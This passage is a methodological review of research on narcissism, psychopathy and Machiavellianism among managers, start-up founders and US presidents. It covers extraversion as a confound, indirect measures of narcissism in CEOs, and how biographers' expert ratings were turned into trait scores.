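Grijalva and colleagues attribute the whole link between narcissism and leadership emergence to extraversion, the trait that covers assertiveness, sociability and energy. Narcissism correlated with extraversion at 0.55 in their data, and an earlier meta-analysis had found that extraversion correlated with emergence at 0.33. If extraversion were the only reason groups picked narcissists as leaders, narcissism should correlate with emergence at 0.55 × 0.33, or about 0.18. The actual correlation was 0.16, no higher than extraversion alone would produce.

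A regression that estimates the effect of narcissism while holding extraversion constant gives the same answer. The coefficient for narcissism falls from 0.16 to −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. If two people are equally extraverted, a group is no more likely to follow the more narcissistic one. However, the calculation combines three correlations from different sets of studies, so it assumes that all three would hold in the same group of people.

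The near-zero coefficient for narcissism after controlling for extraversion is a serious problem for the claim that people reward narcissism itself. Groups do not seem to be drawn to vanity or entitlement, but the coefficient also means that they did not penalise anyone for the unpleasant parts of narcissism. However, psychologists count outgoing assertiveness as part of grandiose narcissism, so controlling for extraversion also removes some of the trait.

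Narcissists can also be overrepresented among leaders even if nobody wants a narcissist, provided that organisations choose leaders for their extraversion. With a correlation of 0.55 between extraversion and narcissism, leaders who were one standard deviation above average in extraversion would be, on average, about half a standard deviation above average in narcissism.

Kennedy and colleagues surveyed 750 university students in Singapore and found that narcissism predicted the intention to become a leader even after accounting for extraversion. Narcissists may therefore put themselves forward more often than other equally outgoing people, even if groups do not prefer them as leaders.

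### Is a moderate amount best?

Grijalva and colleagues suspected that moderately narcissistic leaders were the most effective, which would explain the flat overall relationship between narcissism and effectiveness. They tested this using supervisors' ratings in six American samples totalling 1,713 working adults. All six samples showed a curve in the expected direction, but it was statistically significant in only two. The pooled correlation for the curved part of the relationship was −0.06, which explains less than 0.5 per cent of the differences in ratings.

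The researchers explain this by the mix of mild and extreme statements in narcissism questionnaires. Many people will agree that they have a natural talent for influencing others, and believing this may help a manager. Only strongly narcissistic people tend to agree that they usually show off when they get the chance, which colleagues find tiresome. A leader with a middling score has agreed mostly with the mild statements. In the three samples for which the researchers had results for each statement, the more extreme statements tended to go with worse leadership.

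The "best middle level" of narcissism may therefore be little more than ordinary self-confidence. Schyns and colleagues similarly urge caution because the scale behind the result includes positive aspects of narcissism. But the curve remained when the researchers controlled for extraversion in the four samples that had measured it, so sociability alone cannot explain the curve.

Landay and colleagues found small but consistent curved relationships between psychopathy and leadership emergence, effectiveness and transformational leadership. Landay and Harms suggest that some boldness helps a leader make hard decisions when other people are too frightened to act. A later study, *Psychopathy and leadership effectiveness* (2021), compared leaders' self-descriptions with their subordinates' ratings in two samples, of 178 and 668 pairs, and found little support for any curve. Instead, different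 components of psychopathy had different effects. If moderate scorers are mostly bold while the highest scorers are also mean or reckless, a moderate total score could appear ideal even though no amount of meanness helps.

### Machiavellianism

Few studies have tested whether Machiavellians, who are calculating and want power, become leaders, and their results conflict. Schyns and colleagues cite two. In a 1978 experiment, groups were more likely to choose leaders with medium levels of Machiavellianism than with low or high levels. In a 2016 study, higher Machiavellianism predicted getting a leadership position.

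*Predicting Leader Emergence with Bright and Dark Traits* (2019) found that leaders scored lower on Machiavellianism than non-leaders. When the researchers analysed all nine traits together, Machiavellianism no longer predicted who led; only extraversion, openness and dominance did.

The evidence that Machiavellians want to get ahead is slightly better. Schyns and colleagues cite research in which they were more willing to be dishonest in job interviews. Among the Singapore students, Machiavellianism correlated with the intention to lead at 0.17, but Kennedy and colleagues measured the trait with only four items, and Jones and Paulhus have criticised scales that short. These findings don't show that Machiavellians are overrepresented among leaders.

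### Measuring chief executives from a distance

Chief executives of large companies seldom fill in researchers' personality questionnaires, so researchers look for signs of narcissism in public material. Grijalva and colleagues describe three such measures: the prominence of the chief executive's photograph in the annual report, the chief executive's cash pay divided by that of the next-highest-paid executive, and students' ratings of a biographical sketch written by the researchers. Other measures include the size of the executive's signature, the use of words such as "I" and "me" in speeches, and raters' impressions of a video.

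Each of these measures of narcissism has rival explanations. A designer may have chosen the photograph, and a large pay gap may only be the result of a weak board. People often settle on a signature long before they run a company. A chief executive who says "I" may be taking the blame. Video ratings come closest to how people judge narcissism in ordinary life, but the executive may have rehearsed with a communications department. A proper test would compare each measure with questionnaire scores, or with the judgement of people who work closely with the executive.

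Grijalva and colleagues also worried about bias, because researchers who invent their own measure of narcissism and choose the measure of success could unintentionally produce the result they expect. Across six samples covering 1,402 leaders, however, the indirect measures had an average correlation of 0.00 with effectiveness, close to the result from questionnaires. This somewhat eases the concern about bias, but it does not show that the indirect measures are valid, because scores unrelated to anything would also have an average correlation of zero.

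A study by Chatterjee and Hambrick that used indirect measures of this kind gives better evidence that the measures detect something. According to Schyns and colleagues, Chatterjee and Hambrick found that companies with more narcissistic chief executives made more and larger acquisitions and had more extreme, fluctuating results, though not better ones. Random measurement error would not produce that pattern, but unchecked power might, since a chief executive who dominates the board can get a full-page photograph, higher pay and approval for a risky takeover without being unusually narcissistic.

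Even a perfectly valid photograph measure could only compare chief executives with one another. Annual reports do not include comparable photographs of other employees, so the measure cannot show whether chief executives are more narcissistic than the people they employ.

### How people with these traits perform at work

Psychopathic people have a slight advantage in promotion even though the evidence suggests that they are worse at their jobs. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) pooled 245 samples from research published between 1951 and 2011, covering 43,907 people. People higher in Machiavellianism or psychopathy performed worse at work. All three dark-triad traits were associated with more counterproductive behaviour, such as theft, sabotage and bullying.

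The links with psychopathy in that analysis were weak. Roth and Klehe (2025), in *The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks*, found substantially stronger links across 166 samples totalling 49,350 people. More psychopathic employees did their own tasks less well, gave colleagues less voluntary help and behaved more destructively. Some of the apparent harm may come from the method, as Schyns and colleagues warn that studies can exaggerate the effects of dark traits when the same person reports both personality and behaviour. Someone willing to admit to callousness in a survey may also be more willing to admit to misconduct.

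Most of the effects were stronger for secondary psychopathy, the impulsive, hostile and easily stressed form, than for primary psychopathy. *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* (Hedrih, 2026) describes primary psychopathy as cold, fearless and dominant, with little anxiety. This difference could help explain why a trait that harms performance also goes with slightly faster promotion. Impulsive people may lose their jobs or stay at the bottom while calmer ones advance. Bosses may also reward presentation over results, as Babiak suspected the companies he studied did.

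Roth and Klehe also found that the effects of psychopathy varied with age, length of service and rank. The average effect across all employees may therefore not reliably predict how a psychopathic chief executive would perform.

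## Entrepreneurs and founders of technology companies

Founders do not need to be promoted to lead a company. Someone whose colleagues would never recommend them for a management post can still start and run a company, so dark traits could in principle be more common among founders than among managers who rose through the ranks. Whether they are depends on who wants to start a company, who does so, and whose company succeeds.

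In *The role of narcissism in entrepreneurial activity*, Burger, Kanbach and Kraus (2024) reviewed 75 papers and found that researchers applied "entrepreneur" to anyone from a student hoping to start a business one day to a hired manager in a technology firm. They also warn that definite claims often rest on studies of students who have not yet started a business.

### Who wants to start a company

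People with stronger dark traits are more likely to say they want to start a business. *Effect of Narcissism, Psychopathy, and Machiavellianism on Entrepreneurial Intention* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 334 MBA students at Tianjin University in China. Students who scored higher on the dark triad as a whole had stronger intentions to found a company, partly because they were more confident that they could.

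Studies disagree about which dark traits predict the intention to start a business. *Narcissism and entrepreneurship* (Leung, Franken and colleagues, 2021) found that narcissism predicted this intention in all three of its samples of Dutch students. *Your Dark Side Can Motivate You to Start a Business* (McLarty, Skorodziyevskiy and Muldoon, 2025) describes a survey of 345 American employees in which Machiavellianism and psychopathy predicted the intention, but narcissism did not.

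The American study's controls may explain the difference. McLarty and his co-authors held constant the five broad personality traits and three beliefs: that starting a business is a good thing to do, that one can do it, and that other people would approve. A narcissist may want to found a company because he expects to be good at it and admired for it. Comparing him only with people who share those expectations removes much of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

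Some studies do not even measure intentions. For *Individual differences in entrepreneurial tendencies*, M. Inmaculada López-Núñez and her colleagues asked 591 Spanish workers to rate statements about spotting business opportunities and coming up with ideas. Of the three dark traits, narcissism had the strongest link to their scores. But narcissists may overestimate their business sense, as Petrova (2026) points out in *Narcissism and psychopathy linked to entrepreneurial mindsets*. López-Núñez's model accounted for 41 per cent of the differences in scores, but it also included age, sex, the five broad personality traits and whether people were already self-employed, so this figure does not measure the influence of the dark traits alone.

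### Who starts one

Leung and colleagues also compared people who had started businesses with people who had not, and examined how well the businesses did. They used six datasets covering 4,798 people in the Netherlands, France and Japan. The coefficients below show the link with narcissism after the researchers controlled for other characteristics. A coefficient of 0 means no link.

| Question | People studied | Coefficient for narcissism |
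|---|---|---|
| Wants to start a business | 182 Dutch students | 0.27 |
| Wants to start a business | 410 Dutch students | 0.12 |
| Wants to start a business | 228 Dutch students | 0.14 |
| Entrepreneur rather than employee | 2,036 Dutch adults | 0.05 |
| Entrepreneur rather than employee | 1,024 Dutch adults | −0.01 |
| Entrepreneur rather than hired chief executive | Dutch entrepreneurs and heads of smaller firms | 0.13 |
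| Business does well (five measures) | 257 French owners | −0.04 to 0.19 |
| Business does well (three measures) | 340 Japanese owners | 0.03 to 0.11 |

Narcissism has a weak to moderate link with wanting to start a business and almost none with having started one. Before statistical controls were applied, entrepreneurs in the larger Dutch sample scored about 0.06 standard deviations higher on narcissism than employees, while those in the smaller one scored about 0.12 lower. Based on these figures, narcissists are not noticeably overrepresented among people who run their own businesses.

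However, the comparison may hide a real difference, because Leung and colleagues recruited both samples through a company that supplies assessments and training for entrepreneurship coaching. Employees who take such an assessment may be thinking of starting a business, which would make them more like entrepreneurs than the average employee is.

Entrepreneurs differed more in narcissism from hired chief executives, but much of that gap probably reflects other differences between the groups, since the raw correlation of 0.31 fell to 0.13 once the researchers added controls. The chief executives, who ran small and medium-sized Dutch firms, came from a separate survey, and nearly all were men, with an average age of 51. Taken at face value, the results would make them less narcissistic than employees, the opposite of what most people expect.

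Using the longer narcissism questionnaires, Leung and colleagues could also separate three components of the trait. Entitlement and exploitativeness, the component closest to what makes narcissism "dark", was not significantly linked to wanting to start a business or having started one. A liking for leadership and authority best predicted the intention to start one. People who like being in charge naturally find the idea of their own company attractive, even if they are unwilling to exploit anyone.

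*Childhood misbehavior, toxic personality and leadership* (Buser, 2026) provides better evidence on who runs companies, because its sample came from the Dutch population register. In April 2024, members of a long-running survey panel recalled how often as children they had talked back to adults, got into fights, been in trouble with the police and so on. Those who reported more misbehavior were overrepresented among managers and company directors. As adults they were also more narcissistic, manipulative, dishonest and vindictive, and more likely to be physically aggressive. Childhood misbehavior was linked to these adult traits even among people who had reached leadership positions.

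Respondents who answer at random can create false correlations in many surveys of rare traits and rare jobs. Most people say that they seldom or never misbehaved, so someone who clicks answers at random looks like a former delinquent. The same person may also claim by chance to direct a company, which makes delinquency and directing a company appear related. Buser therefore dropped 132 people who had answered implausibly fast or had chosen the middle option every time.

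The study does not show that directors are more narcissistic than other people on average. Even if former troublemakers are overrepresented among directors and unusually narcissistic, the other directors could be less narcissistic than the public. Buser's definition of an entrepreneur excludes freelancers, which makes sense for studying people who build companies, but it includes anyone who has described themselves as the director of a limited company, even if they did not found it.

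The same Dutch panel could supply a direct comparison. *Dark Sides of Personality and Willingness to Lead* (Öztürk, 2025) documents a survey in which panel members responded to 28 statements about dark traits and later answered questions about their ambitions to become entrepreneurs. Researchers can link these answers to the panel's yearly record of who directs a company. None of the studies above measured sadism, so they cannot show whether founders are more likely than other people to enjoy hurting someone. *The Dark Tetrad in Entrepreneurship* (2026), from Tilburg University, examines all four traits, including sadism, in a general population sample, which suits that question.

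### Whose company succeeds

Narcissistic owners are more likely to think their businesses are doing well than to have larger businesses. Narcissism significantly predicted two of the eight measures of success that Leung and colleagues used: French owners' opinion of how they were doing relative to their main competitor, and Japanese owners' turnover. The link with turnover was no longer significant when the researchers used a different set of controls. Narcissism did not predict the number of employees in either country.

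Brownell, Quinn and Bolinger (2024), in *The Triad Divided*, reported a more favourable result for narcissists. They ran two studies of founders and found a positive relationship between narcissism and the performance of new ventures. They had expected all three dark-triad traits to have curved relationships with performance, meaning that the effect of an increase in a trait would depend on how much of it the founder already had. They found such curves only for Machiavellianism and psychopathy.

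They also identified founders' knowledge sharing as a possible reason for the two curves. It helped to explain how Machiavellianism and psychopathy were related to performance at moderate and high levels of those traits. This is plausible because a new firm has few written procedures, so a founder who keeps information to himself can leave everyone else unable to do their jobs.

In *Do Nice Entrepreneurs Finish Last?*, a summary of research for general readers, Katrina Brownell writes that narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy all draw people to entrepreneurship, but only narcissism is associated with better performance. If she is right, Machiavellian and psychopathic people may be more common among founders, but competition between new firms would not further increase their share among founders who succeed.

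Findings on narcissism may conflict partly because the trait's effects change over time. Burger and colleagues conclude that narcissism can help a founder early on but mostly does harm later. A founder with no product or customers has to persuade people to believe in something that does not yet exist, but once the firm has 200 staff, its head has to listen to them. The theory makes sense, but only six of the 75 papers in the review focused on performance, which is little evidence for deciding when the benefits end.

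Studies of existing businesses can also overstate how well narcissistic founders do. Leung and colleagues could only survey French and Japanese owners whose firms were still running. If narcissistic founders take larger risks, more of them may go bankrupt and be missing from such samples, leaving those whose risks paid off. This is a serious possibility because Chatterjee and Hambrick found that companies with narcissistic chief executives had more extreme results.

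### Technology founders

*The Science of Startups* (2023), the largest study of start-up founders, covered 26,781 companies. It used the five standard personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), divided into 30 narrower dimensions, but did not measure dark traits. Founders differed significantly from the general population, and a computer model could distinguish them from employees with 82.5 per cent accuracy. The study identified six types of founder. It counted a company as successful if it had been acquired, had acquired another firm, or had listed on a stock exchange.

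The researchers in this study predicted founders' personalities from their Twitter accounts, not from questionnaires, which makes the 82.5 per cent figure weaker evidence about character. Founders use Twitter to attract customers, recruits and investors, and most employees do not, so the model may have learned to recognise how people write when they have a company to promote.

Agreeableness is the broad trait closest to the dark ones, so if founders were much less agreeable than other people, this would be some reason to suspect they were also more callous or manipulative. But agreeableness covers trust, modesty and willingness to go along with others as well as concern for them. A founder who boasts, doubts what suppliers tell him and refuses to give way in an argument would score low even if he treated his staff kindly. A low score also can't show whether someone is narcissistic, psychopathic,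 Machiavellian or sadistic.

Lang, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics of narcissism in founding teams*, studied narcissism in 911 American technology ventures founded by teams in 2010, following each for up to ten years. Teams with a higher average level of narcissism were more likely to lose a co-founder, and departures were associated with slower growth in staff. The effect was weaker in teams whose members differed more in narcissism. Two founders who both want to be the public face of the company will probably quarrel over it, but one such founder may easily divide the work with a partner who prefers to write software.

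The result depends on an indirect measure, like those used for chief executives. Lang and colleagues scored each founder's LinkedIn profile on the number of photographs, the length of the self-description, and the number of jobs, endorsed skills and credentials listed. Among the 124 founders who also completed a four-item narcissism questionnaire, the two scores correlated at 0.33. The researchers regard this as strong support for the measure, but the two scores share only about 11 per cent of their variance. A long list of patents may also reflect a distinguished career rather than narcissism.

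Founders' departures may partly cause the narcissism scores that predict them. Someone who leaves a start-up usually has a reason to improve their profile while looking for another job, and then has that job to list. If the profiles date from after the departures, founders who left would look more narcissistic than they were at the time.

The LinkedIn score, like the photographs in annual reports, can only compare leaders with one another. Lang and colleagues standardised its components within their own sample, so the average founder scores about zero even if founders as a group differ from other people.

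### Do investors prefer narcissists?

Narcissists make a strong first impression, and a founder may have only a short meeting to win over an investor. If investors mistake confidence for competence, they could unintentionally raise the share of narcissists among well-funded founders.

The evidence is too inconsistent to establish that narcissistic founders are good at raising money. Lang and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Anglin and others as showing that they are, but later in the same paper list it among studies with mixed or U-shaped results. Anglin's team also developed a dictionary for scoring narcissism from the words people use, but a founder may score high on this kind of measure only because they have learned how pitches are supposed to sound.

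Some other research concerns crowdfunding, in which members of the public back projects online. *Million dollar personality*, a review of personality in crowdfunding, cites a 2020 study of narcissism by Bollaert and others, and Lang and colleagues list it among studies in which narcissism did harm. Crowdfunding backers are a poor proxy for venture capitalists, who can question founders in person, call their former colleagues and negotiate seats on the board. A convincing test would compare founders whose businesses are equally promising and see whether the more narcissistic founders received more money.

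### Small businesses, large companies and scandals

Most of the people in these studies are very different from the founders the public has in mind. Leung and colleagues studied French owners with an average of about five employees and Japanese owners with about 14. Even the technology ventures in Lang's sample averaged only 15 employees over the period. An electrician who goes freelance after losing his job is self-employed but may not want to lead anyone, and students can say in a survey that they want to run a company without giving anything up.

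The founder of a billion-dollar company has had to start a firm, raise money, keep it running and usually retain control against investors or co-founders who wanted a change. Each stage could favour different traits, so neither a correlation between narcissism and ambition in students nor the near-zero difference between Dutch entrepreneurs and employees can be assumed to apply to such founders.

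Famous scandals are also poor evidence of how common dark traits are. Burger and colleagues open their review with the scandals at the blood-testing company Theranos and the taxi firm Uber. Such cases attract attention because something went wrong, while considerate founders of profitable companies get little. People also judge the founder's personality in light of what happened.

Scandals would not show how common ruthlessness is among founders, even if everyone judged the founders involved correctly. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 founders are ruthless, and that one in ten ruthless founders causes a national scandal, compared with one in a thousand of the others. Each group would cause about ten scandals. About half the founders in the scandals would therefore be ruthless, although only 1 per cent of all founders are.

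## Forty-two presidents of the United States rated by historians and biographers

Studies of American presidents can include everyone who has held the office, which avoids the bias of judging founders by a few famous scandals. *Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency* (Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues, 2012) used expert ratings to estimate psychopathic traits in the 42 presidents from George Washington to George W. Bush. *The Double-Edged Sword of Grandiose Narcissism* (Watts, Smith and colleagues, 2013) then used the same ratings to estimate narcissism. The two studies shared five authors and most of their data, so neither independently confirms the other.

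### How biographers' answers became trait scores

The psychologists Steven Rubenzer and Thomas Faschingbauer collected the ratings for a project first described in *Assessing the U.S. presidents using the Revised NEO Personality Inventory* (2000). They recruited 121 biographers, journalists and scholars, each an authority on at least one president. The experts answered 596 questions about each president they rated, describing him as he was in the five years before he took office. Some experts rated more than one president, so the project produced 177 ratings, about four per president. Rubenzer and Faschingbauer rated George W. Bush themselves, using biographies.

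Of the 596 questions, 240 came from a standard inventory of the five broad personality traits. It divides each trait into six narrower ones, such as assertiveness, modesty and anxiety, giving 30 scores per president. None of these questions was about psychopathy as such, so Lilienfeld and colleagues estimated psychopathic traits by putting the 30 scores into formulas from *Factors of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory* (Ross, Benning and colleagues, 2008). Ross and colleagues had studied students and prisoners to see how the five broad traits relate to scores on the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, an earlier version of the questionnaire behind the claim that 21 per cent of executives are psychopaths.

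One formula estimates fearless dominance, the inventory's version of boldness, and gives high scores to presidents whose biographers describe them as outgoing, open to new experience, calm and not very accommodating. Another estimates self-centred impulsivity, which Lilienfeld and colleagues call "impulsive antisociality", and gives high scores to those described as emotionally unstable, disagreeable and lacking in self-discipline. The researchers also measured how closely each president matched experts' descriptions of the two main parts of the Psychopathy Checklist. The first part covers interpersonal and emotional traits, and the second covers an impulsive, antisocial way of life.

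### Which traits go with greatness and which with misconduct

Lilienfeld and colleagues measured presidential performance using several surveys of historians. The largest were a 2009 poll by the television network C-SPAN, in which 62 historians rated presidents on ten aspects of the job, and a 2010 Siena College poll of 238 historians. They also used historical facts, such as whether members of Congress had introduced resolutions to impeach the president, and an index that combined 12 surveys of overall greatness.

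The table shows how much of the variation in each outcome the two traits explained, as the researchers calculated it. A dash means the link was not statistically significant.

| Outcome | Fearless dominance | Self-centred impulsivity |
|---|---|---|
| Greatness, 12 surveys combined | 4.3% | – |
| Overall performance (C-SPAN) | 3.6% | – |
| Public persuasiveness (C-SPAN) | 6.4% | – |
| Crisis management (C-SPAN) | 4.4% | – |
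| Willingness to take risks (Siena) | 5.4% | 2.9% |
| Impeachment resolutions | – | 8.6% |
| Tolerating unethical behaviour in subordinates | – | 17.2% |

Historians gave bolder presidents better ratings, especially for persuading the public and setting an agenda. Boldness was not significantly related to ratings of moral authority or integrity. Self-centred impulsivity was almost unrelated to rated performance, but presidents who scored higher on it faced more impeachment resolutions and tolerated more misconduct by their staff.

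Theodore Roosevelt scored highest for boldness, followed by John F. Kennedy, Franklin D. Roosevelt, Ronald Reagan and Rutherford B. Hayes. William Howard Taft scored lowest, three standard deviations below Theodore Roosevelt. Abraham Lincoln, whom historians usually rank at or near the top for greatness, scored slightly below the presidential average for boldness. Lilienfeld and colleagues stress that a bold president is not necessarily psychopathic. Theodore Roosevelt, for example, scored only slightly above the presidential average for self-centred impulsivity.

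The researchers describe the links with performance as small, but their percentages are hard to interpret. They divided each test result by 177, the number of ratings, although there are only 42 presidents, each with one score per survey question. Dividing by 42 would raise the figure for persuasiveness from 6.4 to 27 per cent. With 42 independent cases, a simple correlation has to explain about 9 per cent of the variation to be statistically significant. Either the links are stronger than the table suggests, or the tests overstated the certainty of weak links.

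Boldness was significantly linked to 5 of the 10 aspects of performance in the C-SPAN poll and 6 of the 13 analysed from the Siena poll. Chance alone would seldom produce this many links, but the eleven results are not independent, because historians who think well of a president tend to rate him highly on nearly everything. Some of the C-SPAN ratings correlated with one another at 0.96.

The link with overall greatness is also less secure than the link with persuasiveness. Once Lilienfeld and colleagues controlled for time in office, boldness no longer significantly predicted overall performance in any of the four surveys they tested, though it still predicted persuasiveness, agenda-setting and leadership ability. They consider this control very strict because longer service is closely tied to higher ratings. It would be too strict if boldness made presidents great partly by helping them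 win a second term, but the researchers found no significant link between boldness and re-election.

The links with misconduct have a different problem, because the same experts who rated a president's personality also judged whether he tolerated unethical behaviour. A biographer who disliked a president could have marked him down on both. The impeachment resolutions are better evidence, since they come from the historical record.

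### Narcissism, success and ethical trouble

Watts and colleagues estimated grandiose narcissism by adding up the narrower traits most closely related to it in earlier research, mainly high scores on parts of extraversion and low scores on parts of agreeableness. Lyndon B. Johnson scored highest, followed by Theodore Roosevelt, Andrew Jackson, Franklin D. Roosevelt and Kennedy. Millard Fillmore scored lowest.

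More narcissistic presidents scored higher on the combined index of greatness and on ratings of persuasiveness, crisis management and agenda-setting. Narcissism explained between 2 and 3 per cent of the variation in each, calculated the same way. It did not significantly predict overall performance in the C-SPAN poll. In an article excerpted by eScienceCommons (2015), the researchers called the relation with overall success "small to moderate in magnitude".

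Narcissistic presidents also behaved worse, according to their biographers. Grandiose narcissism explained 11 per cent of the variation in scores on a scale of unethical behaviour that included abuse of power, stealing, cheating on taxes and extramarital affairs. These ratings have the same weakness as those in the earlier study, because each expert rated both a president's personality and his misconduct. A measure of scandals in office that did not come from these experts had no significant link with narcissism.

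Narcissism explained 23 per cent of the variation in whether a president faced impeachment proceedings, the most striking figure in the study. Very few presidents have faced them, so this result could depend on three men. In a similar check, Lilienfeld and colleagues name the three as Jackson, Nixon and Clinton. The House of Representatives never impeached Andrew Jackson, but it did impeach Andrew Johnson, so "Jackson" is probably a slip. If the data contain the same error, it would matter a great deal because there are so few cases.

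Watts and colleagues call narcissism a "double-edged sword", but their further analysis suggests that two separate traits may explain its links with success and misconduct. Nearly all the links with success disappeared when they controlled for extraversion, and the links with misconduct disappeared when they controlled for agreeableness. Outgoing presidents may therefore get better reviews and disagreeable ones may get into more trouble, while presidents who are both score high on narcissism. This fits research on ordinary organisations, where extraversion accounts for narcissists' advantage in becoming leaders.

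Rubenzer and Faschingbauer's project had similar results. According to History News Network's *How Psychologists Rate Presidents*, measures of good character had little relation to historians' rankings of greatness, but presidents who lacked character had more ethical problems in office. More successful presidents also tended to be more deceitful, and the article cites Franklin D. Roosevelt as a president for whom deceit was useful.

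Narcissism may also affect how long presidents fight wars. Harden (2021), in *Leader Narcissism, Inflated Self-Image Maintenance, and War Duration*, applied a different narcissism formula to the same expert ratings for 19 presidents who served between 1897 and 2008. Johnson, Theodore Roosevelt and Nixon scored highest, and wars lasted longer under more narcissistic presidents. Vietnam accounts for most of Johnson's and Nixon's days at war, but the link remained when Harden included a control that in effect singles out that war. Still, the analysis covers only 11 wars, too few to separate a president's personality from everything else that prolongs a war.

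### Do presidents score higher than the public?

These links with greatness or misconduct cannot show that dark traits are overrepresented among presidents, because they come from comparing presidents only with each other. Bolder presidents could get better ratings even if all 42 were more timid than the average voter.

Both teams also compared presidents with ordinary people, using the personality inventory's published norms. The differences below are in standard deviations. The last column shows how closely two experts on the same president typically agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Vulnerable narcissism is the insecure, withdrawn form of the trait.

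| Trait | Presidents' average above the public's | Agreement between two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Grandiose narcissism | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Psychopathy: interpersonal and emotional traits | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Fearless dominance | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Psychopathy: impulsive, antisocial way of life | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Self-centred impulsivity | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Vulnerable narcissism | 0.01 | 0.33 |

If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the average president would be more narcissistic than about 78 per cent of the public and bolder than about 66 per cent. Presidents would be about as impulsive as everyone else.

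The main reason to doubt these gaps is that different kinds of people rated the presidents and the public. The inventory's designers intended this version for people rating a relative, friend or acquaintance. A wife rating her husband's modesty has different evidence from a biographer rating Lyndon Johnson's from the archives, and she is probably kinder. This difference could make presidents look more arrogant than they were. But if biographers were harsher about everything, presidents should also have scored well above the public on impulsivity and vulnerable narcissism, and they did not.

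Biographers could also have hidden a real gap between presidents and other people by comparing presidents with one another. A biographer of Taft may call him timid because he was less bold than Theodore Roosevelt, although a man who becomes president is unlikely to be timid by ordinary standards.

The gaps between presidents and the public may also be the wrong size. Both teams divided the gaps by the spread of scores among presidents, although the spread among the public would have been more useful. They probably had no choice, because norms for each narrow trait are enough to calculate the public's average on a combined score but not the spread of those scores. If presidents resemble one another more than ordinary people do, the true gaps are smaller than the table shows. Sex could also explain part of the gaps, since all 42 presidents were men and neither team reports restricting the comparison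 to men.

The ratings are fairly good evidence that presidents have been unusually assertive and self-promoting. Rubenzer and Faschingbauer found that presidents were more assertive, more ambitious and less straightforward than average Americans, and shy, unambitious people seem unlikely to reach the White House often. The evidence that presidents are more callous is much weaker. It rests mainly on the 0.74 for the interpersonal and emotional traits of psychopathy, which include lack of guilt, and experts agreed least on this score. The gap in fearless dominance, whose place in psychopathy is disputed, provides little evidence about callousness.

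### Have presidents become more narcissistic?

Watts and colleagues found that grandiose narcissism rose significantly from Washington to George W. Bush. The increase was no longer significant once they controlled for extraversion, which had also risen. The increase in extraversion also disappeared when they controlled for narcissism, so the data cannot show which of the two changed. According to History News Network, recent presidents have been more extraverted than about 90 per cent of Americans, whereas early presidents tended to be more introverted than most Americans today. Averages across all presidents may therefore understate how much modern presidents differ from the public.

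One explanation is that mass media reward politicians who perform well in public. Another is that biographers can see flamboyance more easily in a president who appears on film than in one who left only letters. Watts and colleagues doubt the second because scores for some traits, including features of schizoid and avoidant personality disorder, fell over time. They argue that all the scores should have risen if biographers had merely noticed more in recent presidents.

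This is a weak reply, because people with those two disorders are withdrawn. Film of a president laughing with a crowd could lead raters to score him as more flamboyant and less withdrawn. The trend may be real, but these ratings cannot establish it.

### Hindsight and fame

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a known outcome as having been predictable, and to remember or interpret earlier events to fit it. Rubenzer and Faschingbauer tried to limit it by asking raters about the five years before each president took office. But the raters still knew how each presidency turned out. Those who rated Nixon as he was in the mid-1960s, for example, knew about Watergate and may have judged his earlier conduct in light of it.

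Lilienfeld and colleagues give three reasons why hindsight is unlikely to explain their results fully. The experts did not know that anyone would use their answers to estimate boldness. Bolder presidents also did better in areas with no obvious connection to boldness, such as relations with Congress. And many of the links remained after the researchers controlled for qualities that people associate with great presidents, such as intellectual brilliance.

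The first reason is not very strong. A historian who considers Theodore Roosevelt a great and forceful president will probably rate him as assertive and calm under pressure, and these answers raise his boldness score whether or not the historian knows the formula. The second reason could even support the critics, because a good general impression of a president would improve all his ratings, including the one for relations with Congress. But it should also have improved his ratings for moral authority, and boldness had no significant link with those, so hindsight is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

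Watts and colleagues add that narcissism was linked to both good and bad outcomes, which a simple bias for or against a president would not produce. This is a better argument, but a more specific bias could still produce the pattern. Biographers know which presidents dominated their era and which ones cheated, and that knowledge can influence how they rate a president's character.

Some historians took part in both the personality ratings and the performance surveys. Lilienfeld and colleagues removed eight of them from the C-SPAN data and got nearly the same results. They also found a significant link between boldness and overall rank in a poll of eight journalists by *The Times* of London, and a link just short of significance in a survey of 47 British scholars. The results therefore don't come from counting a few people's opinions twice, but they could still reflect the presidents' shared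 reputations, because British scholars read many of the same books as American ones.

Hiding the president's name from the judges is a better safeguard. In *Presidential personality*, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton (1986) had judges use a list of adjectives to rate 39 presidents from personality profiles compiled from biographies. Simonton (2006) explains in *Presidential IQ, Openness, Intellectual Brilliance, and Leadership* that the profiles left out identifying information. Lilienfeld and colleagues found that their boldness scores correlated at 0.48 with Simonton's scores for forcefulness. This is fairly reassuring, since a judge who does not know that he is reading about Theodore Roosevelt cannot be influenced by Roosevelt's fame. But a president's fame could still have influenced the biographers whose words went into the profiles, because they knew whom they were writing about.

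Fame could have another effect, because bolder presidents tended to have more expert raters (r = 0.26). Lilienfeld and colleagues report this correlation as highly significant, but it would not be significant if they had used the 42 presidents as the sample size instead of the 177 ratings. If the link is real, bold presidents may have achieved more that deserved a biography, or they may be more enjoyable to write about.

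### Raters, formulas and small numbers

Experts agreed only moderately on boldness (0.56) and less on self-centred impulsivity (0.34), which Lilienfeld and colleagues say is normal for personality ratings. Averaging several experts' ratings also makes the scores more reliable. With four experts per president, two separate panels should agree at about 0.84 on boldness and 0.67 on impulsivity. The lower reliability of the impulsivity scores may partly explain why they did not predict historians' ratings of performance.

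When the researchers left out the six presidents who had only one rater each, the links between boldness and performance became slightly stronger, so careless scoring by those raters did not create the links. Several experts judging the same person can still disagree. Joly and Hofmans (2023), in *How Reliable Are Personality Judgments by Political Experts?*, asked seven Belgian experts to rate Donald Trump and found acceptable agreement on only one of the five broad traits, agreeableness. They also cite conflicting evidence on whether experts' political views distort their ratings.

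High agreement among the experts would not prove them right, because biographers of the same president use the same archives and read one another's books. If an early biographer invented a story about a president's courage, later ones could all repeat it and agree perfectly.

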